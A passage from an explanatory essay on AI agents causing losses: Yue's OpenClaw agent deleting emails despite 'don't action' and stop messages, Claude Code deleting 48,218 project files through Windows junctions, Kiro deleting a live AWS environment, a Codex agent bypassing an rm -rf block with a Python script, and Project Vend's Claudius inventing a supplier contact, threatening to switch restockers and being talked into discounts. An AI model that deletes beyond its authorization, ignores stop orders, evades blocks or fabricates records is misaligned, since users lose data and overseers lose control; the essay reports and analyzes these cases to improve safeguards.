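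Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault, and he has since said that he does not blame Claude. He had overruled its advice, switched off the prompts and let the destroy command run. But the agent had instructions to leave production alone, and it still put the production state in place and then proposed destroying everything listed there. Taking responsibility is to his credit, but it should not hide the agent's error, which its developer could work on.

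### What each side changed

Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, that volume deletions through the API would now wait 48 hours, as in the dashboard. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each token clearer. The delay gives a person two days to notice and undo a deletion, but doesn't require anyone to approve it beforehand. Two days is ample when a live service goes down, but might not be enough for a volume that nobody checks over a long weekend.

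Cooper and Abdelwahab also promoted Guardrails, a product that lets administrators disable certain actions for other team members. When Abdelwahab wrote, it had two policies, one restricting the creation of public domains and the other restricting a kind of public network connection. Neither would have stopped the deletion.

Crane directs most of his proposed remedies at vendors. He wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, for example by text message or email. He told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day, but that existing tools are designed for a human in the loop.

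Grigorev made more extensive changes. Immediately after the incident, he stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. The agent could help generate a plan, but he would review it and run the commands himself. He moved the state file to online storage and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, while acknowledging that someone with enough access can turn it off. He also set up backups that Terraform does not manage, and an automatic nightly job that rebuilds the database from the latest backup and checks that it can be read.

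In the interview, he says he trusts limiting access more than blocking commands. He recalls a post about a user who had barred OpenAI's Codex from running `rm -rf`, a command that deletes whole folders. The agent then wrote a Python script that did the same thing. For anything serious, he says, an agent should have no way to reach production. He has not gone that far himself. His two projects now have separate Terraform setups but still share one AWS account, because he works alone and does not want the extra upkeep.

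## An inbox, a project folder and a professor's notes (February to November 2026)

Crane and Grigorev ran live systems that other people depended on, but agents have caused similar losses while doing routine tasks on a user's own computer. In 2026, one user asked an agent for help sorting email, another for help refreshing a test copy of a project, and a third for help renumbering pages. Each agent deleted things its user wanted to keep.

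Most of the evidence comes from the users' own posts. Summer Yue and William Baude wrote on X, and both published parts of their exchanges with the agent. The developer who lost the project folder has since deleted his Reddit post, so the source for his account is now press summaries of that post.

### Yue's inbox

Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to get AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini and messaging it from her phone. After it had spent weeks going through a small test inbox and suggesting what to archive or delete, without trouble, she had it work on her real inbox.

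The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces her posts. She had told the agent to check this inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

Yue also posted a screenshot of the chat, which Willison describes. The agent posted its commands as it ran them, and one included a comment about a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and by 6:03 she was typing in capitals. The agent kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini, in her words, "like I was defusing a bomb". According to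 Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she then killed all the agent's processes.

Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so if the commands did what their comments described, Yue could probably have recovered most of the mail. She doesn't say in the quoted posts whether she did.

### How compaction can drop an instruction

Yue's own explanation is that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. The mechanism would work like this:

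1. Yue's instruction enters the prompt as one short message.
2. The agent searches the mailbox, and each result lengthens the prompt. If an email takes up 300 words, twenty emails add 6,000 words and two thousand add 600,000.
3. The prompt nears the model's limit, and the harness puts a summary in place of the older messages.
4. The summary must be much shorter than the messages it replaces, so most details go. A list of what the agent has found and still has to do is obviously useful for continuing the work. A condition that the user mentioned once is easier to leave out.
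5. The agent continues from the summary. If the condition is missing, the model's prompt describes a half-finished cleanup and contains no reason to wait.

If this explanation is right, weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox were poor evidence of how the agent would behave on the real one. The agent waited while the instruction was in its prompt. A small inbox would rarely, if ever, have filled the prompt, so the trial did not test what the agent would do once the instruction was gone. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", though many careful people would have tested the agent the same way.

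The order of her requests may have made things worse. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old email from some of her other accounts when she asked it to look at this one "too". It was allowed to act in those accounts. If the summary recorded the general task and added this inbox to the list, it would have turned a request for suggestions into a request for a cleanup. This is an inference from the order of events, since the summary is not public.

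Compaction is the most likely cause, but no one has independently confirmed it. CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, makes this point and adds that Yue's exact setup is unknown. The agent might also have confused the two tasks without compaction.

Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her order to wait. It answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", and added that she had good reason to be upset. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes this reply alongside the explanation that compaction removed the instruction, but does not mention that the two seem to conflict. If the instruction was gone, the agent could not have remembered it in the ordinary sense. It may simply have agreed with her, since her question put the instruction back into the prompt and models readily agree with upset users. It may also have found her original message in a saved log.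 Or possibly the summary kept the instruction and the model deleted the mail anyway. Only the prompt as it stood just before the first deletion would show which explanation is correct.

Agents other than OpenClaw also lose instructions, as the file reports collected by Zhong and colleagues show. Users can reduce the risk by putting a rule in the standing instructions, which the harness normally adds back to the prompt after compaction. An agent can still break a rule in its prompt, as Replit's agent did when it violated the freeze Lemkin had put in such a file.

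### Why her messages did not stop the agent

A message typed into a chat reaches the model only when the harness next sends the model a prompt. Some harnesses insert new messages between tool calls. Others hold them until the agent has finished its task, so the user can't interrupt the task by sending a message that says "stop".

Even a message delivered immediately would not interrupt a command that is already running. One of the agent's comments was "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that command looped over the whole mailbox, the harness would not have called the model again until the loop ended, so the model had no part in the individual deletions. A model that receives the message in time can still fail to follow it.

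The screenshot shows only that commands continued for about three minutes after her first question, not which of these things happened. Killing the processes worked because it ended the programs carrying out the commands, regardless of what the model had read.

According to CoClaw, OpenClaw's documentation already treated stopping an agent and approving its actions as separate controls. Yue may therefore have been able to halt the agent from her phone, perhaps by sending a specific command instead of the sentences she wrote. If so, it was a lot to expect her to send the right command while watching her email disappear.

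An approval gate in the harness would have suited Yue better because it would not have depended on the prompt. She had tried to create a gate with her instruction, but the instruction existed only as text in the prompt, where a summary could drop it. CoClaw describes a harness gate in the documentation for Lobster, an OpenClaw component which requires the user to approve a plan of action before any tool runs. There is no evidence that Yue was using Lobster.

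She would almost certainly have refused, because the comments about trashing everything were in plain English and she had forbidden even a single deletion. She did see the commands and object to them, but the agent was showing them to her without waiting for an answer.

Read-only access would have been an even simpler protection. Gmail lets users grant it to an application, and an agent that only suggests deletions needs nothing more. Yue's agent needed broader access to other accounts, where it was also archiving mail, but she could have given it read-only access to this one. Its permission would then have matched its authorization, and it could not have deleted mail from this account even after losing the instruction.

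### The copy that led back to the original

In the September case, Claude Code deleted files on a Windows computer. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software for analyzing historical stock-options data. It had completed most of its tasks and was rebuilding a test environment when the deletion happened. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* gives the developer's figures as 48,218 files in 103 seconds.

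Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of his project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions.

A directory junction is an entry on a Windows disk that looks like a folder but holds only the address of another folder. When a program opens the junction, Windows redirects it to that other folder, usually without the program detecting the change. Someone making a test copy of a project can save space by creating a junction at `mirror\data` that points to the project's large data folder, `project\data`, instead of copying that folder. The file `prices.csv` then appears in both places, but the disk holds it only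 once, so deleting `mirror\data\prices.csv` deletes the original.

To remove such a mirror safely, a script has to check whether each folder is a junction and, if it is, delete only the link. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script instead left the junctions in place and deleted the files they led to. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 to the working project.

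They included files in the `.git` folder, which holds the project's history. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server, and other Reddit users criticized him for this, according to SC Media UK. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The figures are consistent, though, and deletion scripts are known to fail in this way.

The developer's exact instructions are less certain. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, says the developer told the agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". Antipov and SC Media UK do not mention this instruction, and Cross does not link to a source for it. The wording matters little for judging authorization, because a request to refresh a copy does not authorize anyone to delete the original, with or without a warning.

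### What an approval prompt would have shown

It is unclear from the summaries whether Claude Code asked before it ran the script. An approval prompt probably would not have helped much. If it had shown only the command that started the script, the developer would have seen a cleanup of the old mirror, which he had good reason to expect. If it had shown the code, he would have had to notice that a check for junctions was missing.

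Even a full list of files might have looked right. The script reached the originals through links in the mirror, so a simple list would have shown every path as inside the mirror. The total might not have alarmed him either, because someone who thought of the mirror as a complete copy would expect it to contain about as many files as the project. A useful warning would have required following each link to find where the files really were, and then reporting, for instance, that 48,218 of the files due for deletion were outside the mirror.

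In another case, the user did approve the work. In a Cursor forum thread, *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, the user recalls that the agent explained a problem and offered to fix it. After getting permission, it deleted about 128 GB from the main drive, including most of the desktop. According to the agent's later explanation, it had meant to remove one leftover build folder with `rmdir /s /q`, a Windows command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Faulty quotation marks broke the folder's path into pieces, and the command acted on the wrong location. The user, who had backups, had approved a harmless description of the fix.

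Antipov recommends checking deletion commands before they run, and also points to Claude Code's sandbox, which restricts the files that commands can reach. The built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without WSL2, a way of running Linux inside Windows. Even a working sandbox might not have saved this project, because an agent repairing a project normally has permission to change its files. The sandbox would have helped only if its boundary had separated the mirror from the originals.

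Claude Code reported the damage promptly, but only after the script had finished. In Antipov's Russian rendering, it addressed the developer as Craig and told him to stop and read because it had broken something. That is better conduct than Zhong and colleagues found in most of their file incidents.

### Lost authorization and misread situations

Yue's and Craig's agents both deleted things their users had not agreed to delete, but they made different errors. If Yue is right about compaction, the limit she had set was no longer in her agent's context. Craig's agent seems to have kept to its task of replacing the old copy, but to have been wrong about what that copy contained.

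Repeating the instruction every so often might well have saved Yue's mail, because each repetition would have put the limit back into the prompt. Repetition would not have helped Craig. His agent would have agreed to delete only the copy and then run the same script, because it had misidentified what the script would delete. Asking an agent to restate its limits before a risky step has the same weakness, since it can reveal a forgotten instruction but not a misunderstood folder.

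Craig's agent should have checked the disk for junctions before deleting the old mirror, or renamed the mirror instead, which would have left the originals untouched. Many standard deletion tools remove a link without following it, so writing a new script added a risk that an existing tool might have avoided. Developers can train or instruct a model to look for links before deleting a folder, which a general instruction to respect the user's wishes would not teach it to do.

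Grigorev's case was closer to Craig's than to Yue's, because he shared his agent's mistake about what the command would delete. Yue knew exactly what she had asked for, so a simple prompt would have been enough.

### Baude's lecture notes

William Baude teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago. On 4 November, the date Cross gives, he asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He wrote on X that while he was out Claude had deleted a year of constitutional law lectures and his current syllabus (quoted in Russian translation in Карпенко, 2026, *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude*). He thought other users should know this could happen.

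Говорит Москва's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* reports that the professor came back to a message in which Claude admitted the error. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness." The words "You're right to be angry" suggest that Claude was replying to a complaint, so this may not be the message the professor found after lunch.

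Calling the agent careless describes the result but does not explain why it deleted files during a renumbering job. Cross notes that neither the model nor the program that gave it access to his files is public. One guess is that the agent made new versions of the documents and then deleted what it took for leftovers. Others are that it used a file pattern that matched too much or mistook one folder for another. The request concerned old notes and plainly did not cover the current syllabus, but it is unknown whether the agent misread the folder or decided on its own to tidy up.

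An approval prompt that named the files could have worked well here. Even without understanding the command, Baude could have seen that renumbering old notes should not require deleting his syllabus for the current term. A request to run a script with a harmless-sounding name would not have revealed the problem.

Either prompt would also have held up the work until he got back. That is a drawback, because people hand over dull jobs so that they can do something else, and a user who returns to an unanswered question and unnumbered pages may well switch the prompts off. A check that allowed ordinary edits and held only deletions for approval would have protected his files while letting the agent work during his lunch.

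He recovered everything through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files and, for a limited time, deleted ones. Cross rightly stresses that the agent could not reach this history. Synchronization alone would not have protected the files, since Dropbox normally copies deletions to the user's other devices. Craig's Git history also recorded earlier versions, but he kept its only current copy in the project folder.

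## Amazon's outages and the approvals that did not prevent them (2025 and 2026)

Yue, Craig and Baude had nobody else to check what their agents did, but Amazon has a large engineering staff and rules about who must approve a change to a live system. Even so, an agent took down a service at AWS, its cloud division, in December 2025. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages in one week, one involving an engineer who had followed bad advice from an AI tool.

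Amazon disputes much of the reporting on these events. The reports rely on unnamed employees and internal documents. Amazon has responded with short public statements and has kept its postmortem of the December incident internal.

### The Kiro incident

AWS launched the coding agent Kiro in July 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a live system in mid-December. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on cloud services.

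Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes the action as a teardown and replacement using CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform. Quinn gives no source for this, but it fits the reported wording. Such a rebuild is an ordinary repair in a test environment, but on a live system customers lose the service until the rebuild is complete.

In its public reply, Amazon called this an "extremely limited event" that affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. It had already told the Financial Times that AI tools were involved only by coincidence and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

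The employees also described an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then published a statement calling the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. This disruption therefore seems to be real, but too little is public to learn much from it.

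### Two gates, and how an agent can miss both

Kiro should have needed two approvals to change the live service. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action. Company practice also normally requires a second person to approve such a change. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* describes the requirement as sign-off from two people, which may mean the engineer running the agent and one colleague.

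In AWS, a person or program sends requests under a role, which is a set of permissions. AWS enforces the second approval only if the role cannot change the live system until a colleague approves. If the role has standing access, AWS carries out the request immediately, without telling the colleague.

An agent running on an engineer's computer commonly uses the engineer's own credentials, so its requests to AWS look like the engineer's and carry the permissions the company gave that person. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator in this way, and that the engineers in both incidents had not needed a second person's approval. If Amazon is right about the misconfigured role, Kiro had no control to bypass. It would have had an over-broad credential from the start, unlike PocketOS's agent, which had to search for one.

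Neither side says whether Kiro asked for approval before deleting the environment. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". That suggests they had turned the approval prompts off, or had approved in advance the kind of command that deleted it.

Kiro's documentation shows how a user could do this, although the pages date from 2026 and the product may have worked differently in December. According to *Terminal integration*, a user can answer a prompt with "Run and Trust", which also approves similar commands in future. The page describes a check of only the start of a command, so a user who trusted everything starting with `npm` would also have approved any unrelated command chained onto the end. *Permissions*, updated in November 2026, describes a stricter system that checks each part of a chained command separately.

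Amazon's statement that Kiro asks before "any action" is also too broad for the 2026 versions. Kiro's *Privacy and security* says that commands need approval by default, but file changes take effect at once in Autopilot, the default mode. In supervised mode, the user reviews those changes, but the page warns that this is "not a security control". The agent has the same access in both modes.

Asking an engineer to approve the deletion could have prevented it. An engineer who knew the service would probably have recognized its name in the request and asked why a repair required deleting it. But an engineer who was busy with a fault and had already accepted that the environment needed rebuilding might have approved the deletion.

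Nobody has published what the engineers asked the agent to do, so it is unclear whether the deletion was an out-of-authorization action. If they had asked for one small change, deleting the environment went far beyond it. If they had told the agent to fix the fault by any means, the deletion was arguably within the request, though still a poor choice. Amazon's explanation, a misconfigured role, accounts for why AWS carried out the deletion, but not for what the engineers had requested or why the agent decided to delete the environment.

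### The retail outages of March 2026

On 10 March, Amazon's retail technology staff met to discuss a run of outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one had widespread effects. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and acknowledged that safeguards for some new uses of generative AI were not fully established.

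*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting began, and cites the Financial Times as having seen both versions. Amazon may have removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, and the edit alone isn't enough to tell which.

Roytburg counts four severe incidents in a single week. NDTV relays details of two of them from internal documents obtained by Business Insider:

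| Date | What customers saw | Reported orders lost | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Wrong delivery times at checkout | 120,000 | Amazon's AI tool Q contributed |
| 5 March | No checkout, prices or account details for nearly six hours | 6.3 million | Staff deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process |

Amazon then published a correction saying that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Roytburg quotes the statement with "agent" in place of "AI tool", so Amazon may have reworded it.

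Amazon does not date the wiki incident. If its statement and the internal documents are both accurate, the incident was probably the 2 March outage, which the documents link to Q. The far larger outage on 5 March would then have had nothing to do with AI. Roytburg's headline attributes the site's crash to the wiki advice, which gives AI too much of the blame. Amazon had an approval process on 5 March, but people deployed the change without using it.

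According to Amazon, the AI tool in the wiki case changed nothing itself. The engineer decided to follow the tool's advice and took the action, which is more human control than an approval prompt provides. That control did not prevent the incident because the engineer did not know that the advice came from an outdated source. Lemkin was in a similar position when Replit's agent told him that his database could not be rolled back.

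Asking the engineer to confirm the change would have added nothing. The tool could have helped by showing which wiki page it had used and the date of its last edit. People who open an old page themselves may notice the date, or the name of a system that no longer exists. A confident summary can leave out those clues. A colleague who knew the system might also have objected, but one who checked the advice against the same wiki would have agreed with it.

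Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description, in which bad advice from an AI tool was one step in the sequence, even if the engineer should have checked it. Amazon's claim that its systems let a single error have too wide an effect is more convincing. Releasing a change to a small share of customers first, for example, limits the damage whether the mistake came from a person, a wiki or an agent.

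### New approvals, reported and denied

After the December incident, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that adding these safeguards afterwards fits poorly with blaming user error. That criticism is weak, since companies use peer review to catch human errors too. The Stack makes the better point that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

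Approving access is also different from approving an action. Suppose a colleague lets an engineer work on the live billing system for an hour to fix a fault, and the engineer hands the job to an agent. If the agent then decides to delete something, the colleague will have approved its access without having seen the deletion. Reviewing the specific change would catch more problems, but it would take more of the colleague's time.

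For the retail site, the Financial Times reported, citing the briefing note, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon denied adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It also told Canadian Occupational Safety that reports of senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change were inaccurate (*Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*).

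Yet the internal documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical retail systems. Engineers had to get two people to review a change, record it in an approval tool and pass automated checks. This fits with Amazon's denial if the reset applied to all changes on those systems, whether or not engineers had used AI. Such a rule would also be more sensible than one aimed at AI, because it would have covered the outage on 5 March and wouldn't rely on engineers to declare when they had used an AI tool.

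Reviews take up experienced engineers' time. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents as a result. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. There is also experimental evidence on whether reviewers catch errors even when they have time.

### A deletion by a human engineer

Amazon argues that the December failure could have occurred "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It had a very similar failure in 2012. AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) describes how a developer deleted live data from its load-balancing service, which spreads incoming traffic across a customer's servers.

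At 12:24 p.m. on Christmas Eve, the developer ran a maintenance process against the production data by mistake and did not notice. The data recorded each load balancer's setup, including which servers it should send traffic to. Existing load balancers kept working at first, but they began to fail when the system tried to change them using incomplete records. Engineers spent hours on the resulting errors before discovering that data was missing.

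At the worst point, the fault affected 6.8% of running load balancers. The team's first attempt to restore the data took several hours and failed. At 12:05 p.m. on Christmas Day, almost 24 hours after the deletion, AWS announced that the service was operating normally.

AWS normally required approval each time someone accessed such data, but it had exempted a very small number of developers and mistakenly made their access permanent. Afterwards it again required them to get approval each time, which it said would have prevented the deletion.

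Amazon is right that a person can cause this kind of failure. In 2012 and apparently again in 2025, a live system lacked an approval step because someone had set up access incorrectly. But "user error" seems too generous to the company, which had identified the hazard and its remedy 13 years earlier. An engineer whose role is broader than expected may also not have configured that role.

The 2012 case does not show that AI's involvement in December was a coincidence. To show that, Amazon would need evidence that agents cause such failures no more often than people doing comparable work. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company has released no data for others to analyze.

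The employees' two incidents don't show whether AI tools made outages more likely either. Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. At that level of use, some outages would involve AI tools even if the tools had no effect on the risk. A useful comparison would be the number of incidents per thousand changes made with and without agents, on systems of similar importance.

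### What an agent changes

Amazon's argument is weaker for "any developer tool" than for manual action. An ordinary deployment script deletes an environment only if someone has written that step into it or instructed it to do so. According to the Financial Times, Kiro itself chose the deletion. An agent with a badly configured role can therefore carry out a deletion that no person had considered.

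AWS makes much the same point in its security guidance, which AWS News' *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* (2026) summarizes. Companies give developers broad permissions partly because they expect developers to recognize a production system and think before deleting it. An agent with the same permissions, according to the guidance, works "at machine speed without human judgment". AWS published this in April 2026, about two months after Amazon said that the same issue could arise with any tool. Kiro's *Security considerations* also warns that a request to "optimize" a customer's rented servers might lead the agent to shut down some that are running.

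Human judgment also has limits, and it helps most when people know what they are about to destroy. The developer in 2012 presumably knew not to delete production data, but didn't realize that the process was running on it. An engineer who knew that Cost Explorer was live would have been unlikely to delete its environment for a routine repair. Nobody has said whether Kiro had the information to tell that the environment was live.

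Agents also increase the number of changes, which can cause more outages even if the agents are as careful as the engineers. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* notes that one agent can propose dozens of code changes in an afternoon, and that unapproved changes reaching production are an old problem which agents "amplify". Suppose one change in 10,000 runs into a gap in the access controls and causes an outage. A team that makes 100 changes a week would have such an outage about once every two years, while a team that makes 2,000 would have one about every five weeks.

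The agent's speed probably mattered less in the December outage. A person can also start a deletion with one command, and most of the 13 hours must have been spent noticing the problem and restoring the service. Speed does more harm when someone is watching and could otherwise step in, as Yue found with her inbox.

Serious outages can also happen without AI. In October 2025, a failure disrupted AWS for about 15 hours, took many well-known apps offline, and did far more damage than the outage linked to Kiro. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* attributes the October failure to a bug in automation software.

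### Separating the agent's permissions from the engineer's

The AWS guidance recommends giving an agent its own, narrower role so that it does not inherit an engineer's permissions. It also describes how a company can treat requests differently when an agent and an engineer share a role. Agents can reach AWS through an intermediary server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Servers run by AWS label each request that passes through them, so a company can let its engineers delete files but refuse the same request from an agent.

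According to the guidance, the agent can again bypass the rule through the shell, because a command sent directly to AWS with the engineer's credentials has no label. A role without delete permissions prevents the agent from deleting anything by either route.

Kiro's developers divide the work in a way that relies less on such labels. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms in the service behind Kiro and leaves the decision to the engineer on duty. The agent only reads information in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can put the others behind an approval gate. In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent had a diagnosis ready in under 14 minutes. The engineer read it and typed a one-sentence decision.

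This arrangement would have kept Kiro from deleting Cost Explorer's environment on its own. It offers less protection against a repeat of the wiki incident, because an engineer woken at half past two has little information beyond the agent's account of the problem.

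## The shop run by Claude in Anthropic's office (2025)

In 2025, a shop that Claude ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office lost money through weeks of small decisions, most of which looked harmless on their own. The losses were less visible than an agent's deletion of a live database, which somebody usually notices within hours.

Anthropic called the experiment Project Vend and ran it with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to manage. Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models operate a vending machine, and the two companies wanted to see how well a model would run a real shop.

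### What Claude decided and what people did

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run it and nicknamed the agent Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder, and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees writing on the chat platform Slack. It could search the web, write emails and change prices at the checkout. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not have fitted into its prompt.

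According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius, the Claude agent running the shop, was to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. He adds that people intercepted and reviewed its emails before anything reached the outside world. Andon Labs staff also restocked the shelves and acted as Claudius's wholesaler without telling it.

The agent therefore dealt with its suppliers through people, but it could set prices, give discounts and make promises to customers without anyone's approval. Those decisions caused most of its losses.

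### How the shop lost money

Anthropic published the loss as a graph of the shop's net value, without giving a total in the text. The steepest drop came from tungsten cubes. An employee jokingly asked for one, and others soon wanted "specialty metal items" too. Tungsten is fairly expensive, but Claudius quoted prices without researching costs, then bought a large number of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. The mistake was in the selling price, so someone reviewing the purchase would have seen an order for goods that customers had asked for.

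Customers also persuaded Claudius to issue discount codes, and others used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. For a time it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up.

Claudius also missed easy profits. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free from the staff fridge next to the shop.

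Claudius did some parts of the job well. It found suppliers quickly, set up a pre-order service when a customer suggested one, and refused requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Many of its customers were also trying to make it misbehave, so it might have lost less money in an ordinary office.

### Why small errors add up

Suppose a snack costs the shop $2.50 and sells for $3. A 25% discount lowers the price to $2.25, so the shop loses 25 cents on each sale. Few people asked to approve one such sale would object. After 400 of them, though, the shop has lost $100, when at full price it would have earned $200. The problem is much easier to see in a monthly total than in a single transaction.

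Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who by one customer's estimate were 99% of its customers. When that customer questioned the policy, Claudius said the customer had made an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A human shopkeeper would probably have remembered accepting the argument, but Claudius depended on its notes and whatever was still in its prompt.

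Persistent customers make this worse. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines the company had installed in the offices of AI and related firms, where people usually tried to trick the agents several times a day. If an agent faces three attempts a day and resists 95% of them, it will give in four or five times a month on average, and its chance of resisting all 90 attempts is about 1%. A concession can also outlast the conversation, as the discount codes did.

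Many of these errors were things Claudius failed to do, such as raising a price or accepting a good offer. Requiring human approval for actions can't catch these omissions, because there is no action to approve. To find them, someone has to look at the accounts and ask why a popular product is losing money.

### The agent in a blazer

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon Simpsons' address, to sign its contract in person.

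The next morning Claudius promised to deliver products to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. The episode ended after it noted that the date was April Fool's Day. It then recorded in its notes a meeting that never took place, in which the security staff explained that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

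The blazer made this episode the best-known part of the experiment, and employees spotted the false claim immediately. An invented meeting in Claudius's notes is harder to notice. Claudius relied on those notes once older messages had left its prompt, so a made-up agreement with a supplier could have influenced its orders weeks later, when nobody remembered the conversation.

### Newer models and required checks

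Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business had added a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London. By the end, it rarely had a week with a negative profit margin, although Anthropic conceded that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

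Anthropic had also given Claudius better tools. Its inventory system now showed what it had paid for each item, customer-management software tracked orders, and payment links let it collect money before ordering. It could use a browser to check prices and delivery times. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay for purchases, so it always had to go through a person. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit.

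Anthropic calls the newer models a major change, but it also lists required procedures among the changes that helped most. It says it rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters". In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a request with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions made it research both before replying. The quotes then had higher prices and longer waits, but they were more realistic.

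The evidence cannot show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic altered the models, tools and instructions in overlapping steps. The customers' behavior also changed, as staff began to tire of pressing for discounts. Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who had not tired of this, test the setups from both phases. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) says the reporters quickly manipulated the agent.

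Andon Labs' safety report gives good reason to doubt that a newer model was enough by itself. One of its agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, launched a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1. It agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold another customer a thousand $50 credits, worth $50,000, for $1,000, and let him pay with the credits he had just bought.

Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000, though it was a promise of future goods and the money had not left the account. The agent reported that the promotion had brought in $40 and would cost about $493,345 to honour. A simple rule against quoting prices below cost would have prevented nearly all of it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also sold goods below cost, but Anthropic described nothing close to this scale.

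The checks that Anthropic added were still instructions to the model, and Claudius could have ignored them as Replit's agent ignored Lemkin's freeze. They seem to have worked better because they required a specific action at a specific moment and gave the agent information it would otherwise have lacked. They also required no human attention, which made them easy to run but meant that people might not notice if the agent skipped one.

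### Who caught the remaining mistakes

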